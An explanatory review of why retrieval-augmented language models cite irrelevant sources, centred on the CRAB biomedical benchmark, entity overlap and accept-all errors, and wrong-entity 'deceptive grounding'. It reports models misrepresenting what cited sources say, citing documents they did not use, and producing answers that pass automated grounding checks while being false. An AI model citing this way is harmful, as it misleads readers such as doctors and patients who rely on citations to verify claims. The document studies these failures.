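# Why retrieval-augmented language models cite irrelevant sources: entity overlap and accepting every source

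## How a model cites retrieved documents, and what makes a citation wrong

A retrieval-augmented language model answers questions using documents that a search step fetches and places in its prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. Developers build such systems because a language model alone is limited to what it learned in training, which may be out of date, and because it sometimes produces fluent but false statements. Retrieved documents let the answer draw on current material. The answer can also cite them, usually with bracketed numbers that link a sentence to a document so that readers can check the claim. But some citations point to documents that are irrelevant to the question, even though the documents exist and the answer describes them accurately.

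### From a question to a cited answer

In an invented example, someone asks a medical assistant whether metformin, a common diabetes drug, is safe for people with kidney disease. Before any question arrives, the system's operator has split a collection of documents into passages, which are often short. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, split Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

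The search step then ranks the passages by how similar they are to the question. In dense retrieval, a neural network turns every passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, and does the same to the question. The network that serves as the baseline in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) produces 1,024 numbers for each text and scales every list to length 1. The score of document d for question q is

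s(q, d) = ⟨e_q, e_d⟩,

which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For lists of length 1 this equals the cosine of the angle between them, so two texts with similar embeddings score close to 1. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Systems often chain two methods. Wallat and colleagues fetched 30 passages with BM25, reordered them with a neural ranker and kept the top five.

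Software numbers those five passages as references and pastes them into the prompt with the question and some rules. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) wrote a typical prompt for their experiments in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Under its rules, the model must answer only from the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" if the passages lack the answer.

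The model generates citation markers the same way it generates words, one token at a time. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) uses this to measure the model's tendency to cite. It compares the scores the model gives to an opening bracket and a full stop at the point where a sentence could end. In a plain system of this kind, no later step compares the finished marker with the reference.

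System designers choose how much text each reference covers, and that choice affects the citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, found that 43 percent cite whole documents and 40 percent cite paragraphs. Single sentences are easier for a reader to check, but *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models cite them worse. For statements where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model cited 8 to 15 sentences in all, its citation score was 0.37 when each reference covered one sentence and 0.67 when each covered eight. However, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the researchers picked the best size after seeing the results. Their explanation is that it is often unclear who or what a lone sentence is about. For example, a sentence beginning "He was the son of" proves little without the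 sentence before it.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

In the process above, the model attaches citation markers as it writes. Alternatively, the model can write a draft without markers, and a second pass then matches each sentence to a document and adds them.

The main direct comparison of citing while writing and citing afterwards is *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, by Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025). They tested four methods of each type on four datasets, nearly all with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and concluded that citing afterwards finds more of the right sources, while citing during writing is more precise. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, the most elaborate method that cites while writing scored 94 percent on citation correctness (a combination of precision and recall) but covered only 27 percent of the sources it should have cited.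 The equivalent method that cites afterwards scored 77 percent and covered 74 percent. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, citing afterwards scored higher on both measures, with 42 percent correctness against 21 and 75 percent coverage against 37.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same words, yet one method scores 75 percent on coverage and 32 percent on recall for the same ALCE answers. The simplest "afterwards" condition has the model answer and insert citation markers in a single response, which is hard to distinguish from citing while writing. Saxena and colleagues also name retrieval as the main source of good citations in both approaches, but on ALCE that simple condition scored 88 percent without a search step, while the version with a search step scored 34 percent.

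Earlier work suggests that whether a model should write its own citations or have them added afterwards depends on how well it cites unaided. In *AGRaME* (2024), a tool that adds citations sentence by sentence did better than models of 4 and 7 billion parameters citing on their own. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar gain from similarity matching, but only for models that cite badly. For models that already cited well, replacing their citations afterwards lowered both precision and recall. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the comparison is still open for large ones.

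Wallat and colleagues object to citing afterwards for a different reason. They argue that a citation added in a second pass cannot show where a sentence came from, because the model had already written the sentence.

### Four questions about a citation

That objection concerns only one of four things a reader might want from a citation: that the document exists, that it is relevant to the user's question, that it supports the sentence citing it, and that the model used it. A citation can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

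Citing sources that don't exist is now the smallest citation problem for retrieval-augmented models. Language models without a search step often invent titles, authors and links, but models that cite retrieved documents by number have little room to do this. Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for retrieval-augmented generation, and in their tests it never cited a number outside the five in its prompt. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked reports by 14 models that cited the open web and found that, for 12 of the models, more than 94 percent of the links worked.

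A reference supports a sentence when it shows the sentence to be true. Wallat and colleagues call this correctness. Researchers usually test it by giving the sentence and the document to another model and asking whether the sentence follows from the document. The same reports did much worse on support. For the 11 proprietary models that Onweller and colleagues tested, between 39 and 77 percent of citations passed. *CiteEval* (2025) argues that even a perfect support score would be too coarse, since a citation can also be redundant or point to a source that deserves little trust.

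Relevance causes more confusion because researchers use the word in two senses. In the looser sense, a source is relevant if it is on the same topic as the *claim* in the report. Onweller and colleagues used this sense, and the proprietary models scored between 81 and 96 percent. The first check in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) works the same way. Neither considers what the user asked. In the stricter sense, a source must contain information that helps answer the user's question, and sharing the question's topic is not enough. *MCiteBench* (2025) scores whether cited sources help answer the query separately from whether they support the statement. In *CRAB* (2025), a benchmark of biomedical questions by Zhong, Chen and colleagues, experts marked a reference as relevant only if its content could answer the query.

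Suppose that, for the metformin question, reference 1 is a prescribing guide with limits for patients with weak kidneys, and reference 2 is a short history of the drug. The model answers the question correctly from reference 1 and then adds, "Metformin has been on sale in the United States since 1995," citing reference 2. Reference 2 exists and supports the sentence, and the model may well have taken the date from it. Anyone checking the answer sentence by sentence would find nothing wrong. But the person asked about kidneys, and reference 2 has nothing about kidneys, so the model should have left that reference out.

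Real answers contain similar errors. Zhong and colleagues show a model answering a question about the uses of ionic compounds in pharmaceuticals. One of its two references was a patent on a salt for explosives and propellants. The model falsely presented the salt as another pharmaceutical application, then described its thermal stability and detonation performance in a second sentence, which matched the patent. It placed the citation at the end of the second sentence. In a milder case from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. It attached citations to the word "novel" and to the title, both of which add nothing, but not to "three months", the part that answered the question.

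Whether the model used the document it cites is the hardest question to settle. Wallat and colleagues define citation faithfulness as requiring that the document was retrieved, supports the claim, and had a causal effect on the claim. The third condition separates faithfulness from support. A model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree. Van Dort and Heuss point out that the text is identical either way, so reading the answer can't show whether the model used the document.

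One can still test for it indirectly. Wallat and colleagues took a few words from an answer by Command-R+, added them to a document that the model had not cited for those words, and ran the question again. If the citation moves to the altered document, the model was probably matching words. With documents that the model had rated relevant but left uncited, this happened in 273 of the 476 cases where the model repeated the original wording, or 57 percent. With documents from unrelated questions, it happened in 12 percent. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a control run in which they added nothing. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After they added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited that summary instead. The citation moved for 14 or 15 percent of cited sentences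 on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9 percent on a third, and 3 percent on a set built from web text.

Wallat and colleagues present 57 percent as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the figure comes from one model and one kind of planted document. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the test can be interpreted another way, because once the words are in the doctored passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages.

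### Why irrelevant references reach the model

Reference 2 is no use for the metformin question, but it was retrieved partly because the search step passes on the five highest-scoring passages, however good or bad they are. When only one passage in the collection answers the question, the other four places go to whichever remaining passages are most similar to the question.

A document can also resemble a question without answering it, as a history of metformin may resemble a question about metformin. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on this with pairs of documents for 250 questions. For a question about who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's name three times and mentioned its mixed reviews. The other contained a sentence with the publisher's name, surrounded by text about a town in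 Nigeria. On pairs like this, the retrievers scored the document with the answer higher less than 10 percent of the time. A repeated name, brevity and a match near the start raised a document's score much more than the presence of an answer did.

Those documents were designed to mislead retrievers, and the retrievers are a few years old. Newer ones have a related weakness. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers, including two recent Qwen models, on pairs of one-sentence passages. One passage stated the relation the question asked about but gave an unexpected answer, while the other named the expected answer but stated a different relation. The more strongly a retriever's underlying language model associated the question with the expected answer, the more the scores shifted towards the passage with the wrong relation, though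 the correlations were modest (0.13 to 0.30).

Neither experiment measures the share of irrelevant references in ordinary use. Khan and Bhuyan's results give a rough hint. Given the top five passages, their Qwen model replied "I don't know" to between 17 and 37 percent of questions, depending on the dataset. This rate depends on the model's own assessment of the passages, which may be too strict or too lenient.

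Zhong and colleagues sort irrelevant references into three kinds: those that are on topic but do not answer the question, such as a history of metformin; those that are off topic, such as a bus timetable; and those that are false, such as a page claiming that metformin cures kidney disease. Calling false references irrelevant is awkward because they do offer an answer, and a sentence copied from one would pass a check of whether the source supports it. Zhong and colleagues consider on-topic references that do not answer the question the main difficulty for current models.

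The names of two common citation errors come from the same benchmark. In an entity overlap error, the model cites an irrelevant reference because it contains the question's key entity (the drug, disease, person or other named thing the question is about). In an accept-all error, the model describes and cites every reference in its prompt, relevant or not. Either error could have produced the sentence about 1995, and a reader would have to check how the model used the other references to tell which.

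## Counting errors reference by reference: the CRAB benchmark

To tell an entity overlap error from an accept-all error, a researcher has to check every reference in the prompt, including those the model left out. The CRAB benchmark makes this possible because experts have already labelled every reference, so scoring only requires checking which reference numbers appear in the model's answer. Zhong and colleagues at the data company Patsnap presented CRAB in November 2025 in the industry track of EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. It tests what they call curation, the ability to cite relevant references and leave out irrelevant ones.

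### Building the benchmark

CRAB has 400 questions, 100 each in English, French, German and Chinese. Biomedical experts wrote them, on topics from basic biology and drug development to regulation and infectious disease. *Benchmarking Biopharmaceuticals Retrieval-Augmented Generation Evaluation* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the same work, adds that the experts held doctorates in the field and earned one dollar for every five items.

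The questions are open-ended, such as "Is the pathogen of brucellosis a bacterium, and why?", and have no model answer. The authors chose this format because a model can often answer a question with a fixed answer from its training, whatever references it receives, and because software that grades by matching words can pass a wrong answer that happens to contain the right term.

For each question, the researchers searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and Google, and kept the top 20 results from the two combined. The experts labelled each result as relevant or irrelevant. When a question had few irrelevant references, or only obviously irrelevant ones, the researchers changed the question and searched again. For example, they changed "The mechanism of action of Oseltamivir" (a flu drug) to "The indications of Oseltamivir", and the experts checked which of the new results failed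 to answer the original question. CRAB contains 2,467 relevant and 1,854 irrelevant references.

The second search is designed to add references that name the right drug but answer a different question, the kind most likely to cause entity overlap errors. In the preprint, Zhong and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that, as search improves, completely irrelevant results will become rare but confusing ones will remain. The argument is reasonable, but the choice means CRAB measures how models handle difficult references and gives little evidence of how often such references turn up in ordinary use.

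Five experts cross-checked the labels, but the paper does not report how often they disagreed. This matters because relevant and irrelevant references can be hard to tell apart. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which drugs treat lymphoma in China. Each reference is a short record with a drug's name, its target in the body, its type, its approval status and the place that first approved it. Three of the five records describe drugs first approved in China, and the experts marked these as relevant. The fourth describes teclistamab, a cancer drug first approved in Europe, and the fifth describes a diabetes drug first approved in South Korea. To exclude the fourth, a model needs information about what teclistamab treats or has to infer from the place of first approval that the record is irrelevant.

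Each test prompt contained two relevant and three irrelevant references, drawn at random and shuffled. This ratio was chosen deliberately and differs from the collection as a whole, where relevant references outnumber irrelevant ones by about four to three. A few questions instead had no relevant references, to imitate a search that finds nothing useful, and the right response to those is to cite nothing.

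### Three scores, worked by hand

CRAB scores a model's citations on precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's citations that point to relevant references. Recall is the share of the relevant references that the model cited. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is low if either is low.

Zhong and colleagues compute two F1 scores and average them. The first, Relevance Precision, measures how well a model cites relevant references. The name is misleading, since the score is not a precision. On the English questions, GPT-4o's Relevance Precision is 67.13, while its precision is 60.58. The second, Irrelevance Suppression, measures how well a model leaves out irrelevant references. They call the average Curation Efficiency.

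Both F1 scores can be written in terms of counts. Suppose a prompt contains R relevant and N irrelevant references, and the model cites a of the relevant ones and b of the irrelevant ones. Then

Relevance Precision = 2a / (a + b + R)

Irrelevance Suppression = 2(N − b) / ((N − b) + (R − a) + N)

With two relevant and three irrelevant references, a model that cites all five gets 4/7, or 57.1 percent, on the first score. It gets 0 on the second because it left nothing out, so its average is 28.6 percent. A model that cites nothing gets 0 on the first score and 6/8, or 75 percent, on the second, for a higher average of 37.5 percent. The same formulas give the other values below.

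| References cited | Relevance Precision | Irrelevance Suppression | Curation Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relevant, no irrelevant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both relevant, one irrelevant | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One relevant, no irrelevant | 66.7 | 85.7 | 76.2 |
| Both relevant, two irrelevant | 66.7 | 50 | 58.3 |
| All five | 57.1 | 0 | 28.6 |
| None | 0 | 75 | 37.5 |

Citing nothing scores higher than citing everything only because most of the references in the prompt are irrelevant. With three relevant and two irrelevant references, as in the lymphoma example, citing everything averages 37.5 and citing nothing averages 28.6. A CRAB score is therefore meaningful only alongside the mix of relevant and irrelevant references in the prompt.

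The scores also depend on the assumption that a good answer cites every relevant reference. If two references report the same fact, a reader may need only one of them, but citing only one lowers a model's score from 100 to 76.2, a slightly bigger penalty than for citing both and adding an irrelevant third. The scores don't measure the answer's content either. In the preprint, Zhong and colleagues state that they assume a model that cites the right references will also write a reasonable answer from them. They present the method as a supplement to checks of the answer's content.

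### From percentages back to counts

The paper reports percentages, which make it hard to picture what a model did. But the appendix also lists each model's precision and recall in enough detail to recover the raw counts. The counts below come from arithmetic on the paper's table and are not printed in the paper.

The models saw 300 irrelevant references, three for each of the 100 English questions. Two relevant references per question would have added 200 more, but the published recall figures are consistent with 194 relevant references and not with 200. That is two for each of 97 questions, so the other three questions must be the ones with no relevant references.

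GPT-5's recall on relevant references was 84.54 percent, which corresponds to 164 of 194. It left out 54 percent of the irrelevant references, or 162 of 300, and cited the other 138. These counts give a precision of 164 out of 302, or 54.30 percent, which matches the figure published in the appendix. The table gives the counts for six models, and for three baselines calculated with the same formulas.

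| English questions | Relevant cited (of 194) | Irrelevant cited (of 300) | Citations that were relevant | Curation Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 120 | 56 | 68% | 71.9 |
| o3-mini | 157 | 103 | 60% | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 146 | 95 | 61% | 70.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 165 | 134 | 55% | 67.0 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 138 | 54% | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 136 | 114 | 54% | 64.8 |
| Coin flip for each reference | 97 | 150 | 39% | about 49 |
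| Cite nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 37.8 |
| Cite everything | 194 | 300 | 39% | 28.2 |

All six models do much better than chance, so they judge relevance to some extent. But even the most selective, Gemini-1.5-pro, cited nearly one in five of the irrelevant references, and GPT-5 cited nearly half. Several models outside the table cited more than half.

Models with almost the same overall score can make very different errors. Gemini-1.5-pro and o3-mini scored less than half a point apart, but Gemini-1.5-pro missed 74 relevant references, twice as many as o3-mini, while o3-mini cited nearly twice as many irrelevant ones. Someone compiling a safety review, where missing a study can have serious consequences, would probably prefer o3-mini. A patient who can't tell good sources from bad might be better off with Gemini-1.5-pro.

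The same trade-off explains why GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4o. It found 18 more relevant references but cited 43 more irrelevant ones. Its lower score reflects less selective citing and isn't evidence that it understood the references less well.

Most of the difference between models on CRAB comes from how many irrelevant references they cite. Across the ten models in the paper's main results, Relevance Precision, one of the benchmark's two component scores, ranges only from 61 to 69 on the English questions, and a model that cited everything would already get 56. The other component, Irrelevance Suppression, ranges from 50 to 79.

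These percentages apply to CRAB's own mix of references. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged passages that a medical system had retrieved, and only 41 percent of those GPT-4o cited were relevant, compared with 61 percent of its citations in CRAB.

### How far to trust the rankings

The top scorer differs by language. Gemini-1.5-pro leads in English with 71.91, ByteDance's Doubao in French with 73.07, o3-mini in German with 73.97 and GPT-4o in Chinese with 80.46. Nine of the ten main models score higher in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o cited 146 relevant references in both languages, but 42 irrelevant ones in Chinese and 95 in English. Zhong and colleagues do not explain the gap. The irrelevant references supplied with the Chinese questions may have been easier to spot.

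The CRAB results give little support to the paper's claim that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, perform more consistently across languages than open ones because of their size and broader training. GPT-4o's Curation Efficiency varies by about 10 points across the four languages and Claude-3.7-sonnet's by about 11, while the open Qwen-2.5-72B's varies by less than 8. Size doesn't seem to help much on the English questions either. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 scored 69.84, almost level with the 72-billion version at 69.97 and nearly four points above GPT-5.

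The paper gives no error bars, but small differences in the ranking are probably noise. If each irrelevant reference were an independent trial, chance would typically move GPT-4o's 95 wrong citations up or down by about 8. The references come in groups of three per question, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini (95 against 103) is well within that range, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 (95 against 138) is well outside it.

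Differences between the preprint and the conference paper also give some direct evidence of how much a score can move. The preprint's English result for Gemini-1.5-pro works out at 110 relevant and 46 irrelevant citations, ten fewer of each than in the conference paper. The model's overall score in the preprint was 71.24, which put it behind o3-mini, but in the conference paper it is ahead. Zhong and colleagues do not say what changed, but the model may have been updated or written different answers on a second run.

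The paper also compares six large models on each of the five topics and finds that the best-performing model varies by topic. The 100 English questions average only about 20 per topic, so a handful of answers could easily account for the differences between models on a topic.

These results are also dated. The newest models in the paper, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-pro, came out in 2025, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published CRAB scores for later ones. The nearest recent results come from different tasks. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports F1 scores for cited documents on two other question sets, where a Qwen model scored between 49 and 58 depending on the citation method. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers they were given when the prompt set no limit. That experiment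 had no relevance labels, so it can't show how many of those citations were mistakes, but it suggests that prompt instructions affect how much a model cites, which would affect CRAB scores too.

### Misprints in the published scores

CRAB's tables contain several errors, so anyone who uses its numbers should recompute them first. Most of the errors are easy to find using the recovered counts.

DeepSeek-V3's Irrelevance Suppression on the English questions is printed as 64.82, but it should be 68.38. The published precision implies that the model left out 186 of the 300 irrelevant references, which gives the corrected score when put into the formula. The model's overall score is correctly listed as 64.82, and someone seems to have copied that number into the Irrelevance Suppression column too.

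The main results table also repeats the German scores of two models in the French columns. According to the appendix, Claude-3.7-sonnet's French score should be 66.58 instead of 70.23, and Gemini-1.5-pro's should be 70.49 instead of 66.82. The correction reverses their order. The table also has two smaller errors for GPT-5. Its English Relevance Precision should be 66.13 instead of 66.31, and its French precision should be 62.40 instead of 65.40.

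The most misleading error is in the appendix, which swaps the columns for relevant and irrelevant references for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B, a small open model. It lists the model's English recall as 21.33 percent for relevant references and 88.14 percent for irrelevant ones, which would make the model extremely cautious. But no whole number out of the 194 relevant references gives 21.33 percent, while 64 out of the 300 irrelevant ones does. Likewise, 88.14 percent is 171 out of 194. The model therefore left out only 64 of the 300 irrelevant references. The same swap affects its Chinese results.

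In the preprint, Zhong and colleagues conclude that Doubao had the best score for relevant references and the worst among closed models for irrelevant ones. This conclusion relies on Doubao's English scores, whose columns are also swapped. With the columns corrected, Doubao scores 61.65 for relevant references and 74.02 for irrelevant ones, rather than the reverse. The conference paper has new figures for Doubao and drops the claim.

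The results of a separate test, in which models only had to label references as relevant or irrelevant, contain more errors. The ten models' average on irrelevant references should be 72.05, not 71.05. The printed overall scores for GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-pro are 72.62 and 74.39, but the averages of their two parts are 72.04 and 71.63.

### What the human check tested

Counting reference numbers could go wrong if a model cites a reference without using it, or mentions a reference only to dismiss it. To see how often this happens, Zhong and colleagues had their experts read Gemini-1.5-pro's English answers and check whether the text before each citation drew on the reference. If it did not, they treated the reference as uncited.

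The overall score hardly changed, from 71.91 in the automatic count to 72.04 after the experts' corrections. The experts' scores correspond to 119 relevant and 54 irrelevant citations, compared with 120 and 56 before, so they rejected only three of the model's 176 citations. According to the authors, the score rose slightly because the model sometimes explained why it didn't use an irrelevant reference, and the experts gave it credit for that.

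This is good evidence that the automatic count is accurate for Gemini-1.5-pro's citations, but weaker evidence for the benchmark as a whole. The experts who checked the citations had also labelled the references, and they did not reconsider which ones were relevant, so a mistake in the original labels would affect both scores equally. Gemini-1.5-pro also cited the fewest references in English of the ten main models, so it had the fewest chances to cite carelessly. A model that cites twice as many references might more often attach a reference number to an unrelated sentence.

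On its website, Patsnap instead reports that the automatic scores agreed with expert judgement 92.3, 89.7 and 91.5 percent of the time on the three measures. None of these numbers appears in the paper or the preprint. The website's figures for a training experiment with Llama 3 also contradict the paper, so the paper is the safer source.

### Three kinds of wrong citation

Because the scores only count wrong citations, Zhong and colleagues looked for the causes by sorting the English errors of six models by hand into three groups. The first is the entity overlap error, which they illustrate with a question about Salmonella. The second is the accept-all error, which they saw mostly in questions that ask for a list. The third is "lack of expertise", in which the model confuses specialist concepts.

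The paper's example of the third group is a question about which drugs are available as bispecific antibodies against CD47 and PDL1, two proteins that help cancer cells escape the immune system. A bispecific antibody is a single molecule that binds two targets. One reference described JY-207b, a drug that targets both proteins, but listed it as an antibody-drug conjugate, an antibody that carries a toxic drug to the cells it binds. The model included JY-207b in its answer and cited that reference. According to the paper, the model failed to distinguish the two types of drug.

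But the record also names both proteins in the question, which makes it a candidate for entity overlap under the paper's definition. The model may have distinguished the two drug types correctly and still cited the record because it names CD47 and PDL1. Even the relevance label is debatable, since drug developers do make conjugates from bispecific antibodies, and this record lists two targets.

The three groups overlap because they describe different things. Lack of expertise is a possible cause of an error. Entity overlap is a relation between a reference and the question. Accepting everything is a pattern across a whole answer, so one wrong citation is not enough to establish it. A model that cites all five references about the same drug because it doesn't understand the question could fit all three groups. The paper doesn't give a rule for such cases or report whether two people sorting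 the same errors would agree.

Zhong and colleagues show the number of errors of each type only in a bar chart without exact values, so the chart can't support a precise claim about which type is most common. It is also unclear whether they counted wrong citations or whole answers. If they put each wrong citation into exactly one group, the bars should add up to 56 for Gemini-1.5-pro and 103 for o3-mini. The preprint includes a similar chart, but its limitations section says that they cannot currently quantify the three types.

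## Entity overlap: citing a document because it names the same thing

A question about a drug, a disease or a person usually asks for one fact about it. Researchers often write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses the triple (Julius Erving, place of birth, New York City) for the question "In what city was Julius Erving born?" The question supplies the subject and the relation, and the object is the answer.

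A relevant reference has to match both the subject and the relation in the question. A reference about Erving's career matches only the subject, and a model that cites it makes an entity overlap error. A reference about another player's birthplace matches only the relation. If the model presents that birthplace as Erving's, it makes a wrong-entity error. The two errors are easy to confuse because each starts from a partial match, but a check that catches one can miss the other.

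### Same entity, different question

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the entity overlap error with a question about who is more likely to get a Salmonella infection and become severely ill. A good answer would name groups such as young children or people with weak immune systems. One of the references was a US Food and Drug Administration page, and the excerpt in the paper describes how people catch Salmonella, such as by handling contaminated food. The model wrote that "individuals handling contaminated food are more likely to get a Salmonella infection", added that the bacteria can spread from hands to mouth, and cited the page.

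According to the page, people *can* become infected in this way, but the model wrote that some people are *more likely* to be infected than others. A reader could easily miss this change because the new claim is plausible, since people who handle contaminated food are more exposed than people who don't, and because the sentence begins with a group of people, as an answer to a "who" question should.

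In the metformin example, the model copied a fact about the drug's launch unchanged. This is also an entity overlap error, but it is milder than the Salmonella one because the reader can see that the sentence is irrelevant. In the Salmonella case, the model made the irrelevant reference part of its answer.

The ionic compounds case, where the model cited a patent on a salt for explosives, is harder to classify. The key entity is a whole class of substances, and the salt belongs to it. But the question also has a second condition, "in pharmaceuticals", which the patent doesn't meet. The other reference, on zinc compounds as a treatment for arsenic poisoning, meets both. The model repeated the mistake in its conclusion, which lists both treating poisoning and making energetic materials as pharmaceutical uses.

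Zhong and colleagues present this case as an example of weak curation in general and don't assign it to one of their three error types. Entity overlap is a reasonable explanation, but the example shows only two references and the model cited both, so a model that accepts every source would have done the same. If there had been a third reference on an unrelated subject, and the model had left it out but still cited the patent, entity overlap would be the better explanation.

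CRAB's rewritten question about the flu drug oseltamivir asks for its indications (the conditions it treats) instead of its mechanism of action. This keeps the subject but changes the relation, so it can lead to entity overlap errors. The experts still had to check the new results, because a page about the drug's uses can mention in passing that it blocks an enzyme the virus needs to spread.

However, Zhong and colleagues describe the procedure as replacing biomedical *entities* in the question, which their example doesn't do. Taken literally, their description would include replacing oseltamivir with another flu drug. A search for that drug's mechanism would return references that could lead to wrong-entity errors instead. The paper gives only one example and doesn't report how many questions the researchers rewrote each way, so CRAB's irrelevant references may be a mixture of both kinds.

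### Same question, different entity

Suppose a doctor asks whether a new diabetes drug, X, prevents heart attacks. The search step finds no trial of X but returns a trial of an older drug, Y. The model cites that trial and reports its numbers accurately, but presents them as results for X.

In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) measured this error in medical question answering. They named it for its most troubling feature, which is that the answer looks well grounded in real documents. They report that such an answer can pass automated checks for invented content, unfaithfulness to the documents and fake citations.

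One benchmark tested 13 models under varying combinations of conditions. Under the hardest conditions, the error rate ranged from 8 to 87 percent across models. The highest rates come from a stress test and are a poor guide to everyday use, but the spread shows that some models are far less prone to the error than others.

Models with extra training on medical or biomedical text reached rates of up to 86.7 percent, at or near the top of the range. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that specialisation makes the problem worse. This is surprising if models confuse medical entities because they know too little medicine, as CRAB's "lack of expertise" category suggests. But a maximum alone can't show that specialisation is the cause, because specialised models may also differ from the others in size and age. The fairest test would compare each specialised model with the general model it was built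 from.

To find the cause of the error, the researchers removed the clinical evidence about specific drugs from the retrieved documents. The wrong-entity errors disappeared, and every remaining failure was an invented claim. The disappearance was almost guaranteed, since a model can't attribute one drug's trial to another if the trial isn't in the prompt. The invented claims are more informative because they show that the models didn't reliably report the lack of evidence. Caruzzo and colleagues conclude that the same trigger produces both failures. If they are right, removing the misleading reference prevents the false citation but may result in a false claim instead.

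They also measured the error in a deployed system with 740 drug-disease pairs and found a rate of 7.8 percent overall (about 58 pairs) and 13.6 percent for recently approved drugs. One plausible reason for the difference is that few documents exist about a new drug, so the search step fills the remaining places with documents about similar, older drugs. The model will also have been trained on less text about the new drug, which makes it harder for the model to detect a mistake. These figures come from a single system, but they are the best available indication of how often wrong-entity errors occur outside a test designed to provoke them.

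### Checking the entity

As a remedy, Caruzzo and colleagues propose an additional check for whether the cited evidence applies to the entity in the question. They report that no existing evaluation framework includes one. In their tests, 97.0 percent of the answers that the check flagged contained the error (its precision), and the check caught 98.7 percent of the answers with the error (its recall). They compared the check with human judgements, which they weighted because some answers were more likely than others to be selected for human review.

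These results are excellent, but precision depends on how common the error is. If a check had these scores on a set where half the answers contain the error, it would wrongly flag about 3 percent of the good answers. In a system where only 7.8 percent of answers contain the error, the same check's precision would fall to about 73 percent, because there are many more good answers to flag by mistake. Roughly one warning in four would be false, which may still be acceptable if a person reviews each warning.

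The check also has to do more than look for a name. A trial that compares X with Y names both drugs, but the model can still attribute Y's result to X. A finding about a class of drugs may also apply to X without naming it.

Even a perfect check of this kind would pass the Salmonella answer, since the cited page is about Salmonella. Catching the error requires comparing the relation as well, because the question was about who is at risk and the page is about how the infection spreads.

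### When the names or entities are close

Some citations are hard to classify because the entity almost matches. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) pairs a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born with a sentence stating that Robert Todd Lincoln, his eldest son, was born on August 1, 1843. The sentence names the president but gives only his son's birth date. A model that cites this sentence and correctly gives the date as the son's makes an entity overlap error. If the model gives the date as the president's, it makes a wrong-entity error.

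Different people may also share a name. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) uses Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to collect documents about different entities with the same name. For the question "Where was Michael Jordan educated?", the prompt contains documents about several men called Michael Jordan. The models tested often merged facts about different people or didn't make clear which person their answer was about. In these cases a match between names leads directly to a wrong-entity error, so the two errors can have the same cause.

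Models are also worse at ignoring a document when its entity is closely related to the one in the question. *PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by grouping entities into families. A distant document is about an entity from a different family, a sibling document is about another member of the same family, and a parent document contains general information about the family. The paper also replaced the key facts in the documents with made-up values so that a model couldn't answer from memory.

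In one of their examples, the question is when Mozart performed the Turkish March. The correct document gives the date as November 9, 1786. Another document describes a performance of the same piece by the singer Bobby McFerrin and gives an invented date of October 7, 1783, though McFerrin was born in the twentieth century. GPT-4o answered with McFerrin's date, which is the same kind of error as crediting one drug with another drug's trial.

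Tan and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5 models five irrelevant documents at a time and varied only how closely related their entities were. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 95.3 percent of the Chinese questions correctly with five distant documents, but 80.8 percent with one distant, three sibling and one parent document. The 72-billion-parameter model fell only from 95.6 to 92.9 percent. On the English questions, the smaller model dropped about 4 points and the larger one under 2. Larger models therefore seem to resist this kind of confusion better, at least when the correct document is also in the prompt.

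Wu and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of partial match directly. For the question about Erving's birthplace, one of their irrelevant passages describes where C. J. Bonaparte, an unrelated person, lived in Baltimore. A second describes Erving's career and then adds a general introduction to Baltimore. A third, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, describes a memorable game that Erving played in Baltimore. The researchers recorded each model's answer without documents, then counted how often a passage changed it. Closely related passages misled the models more than unrelated ones.

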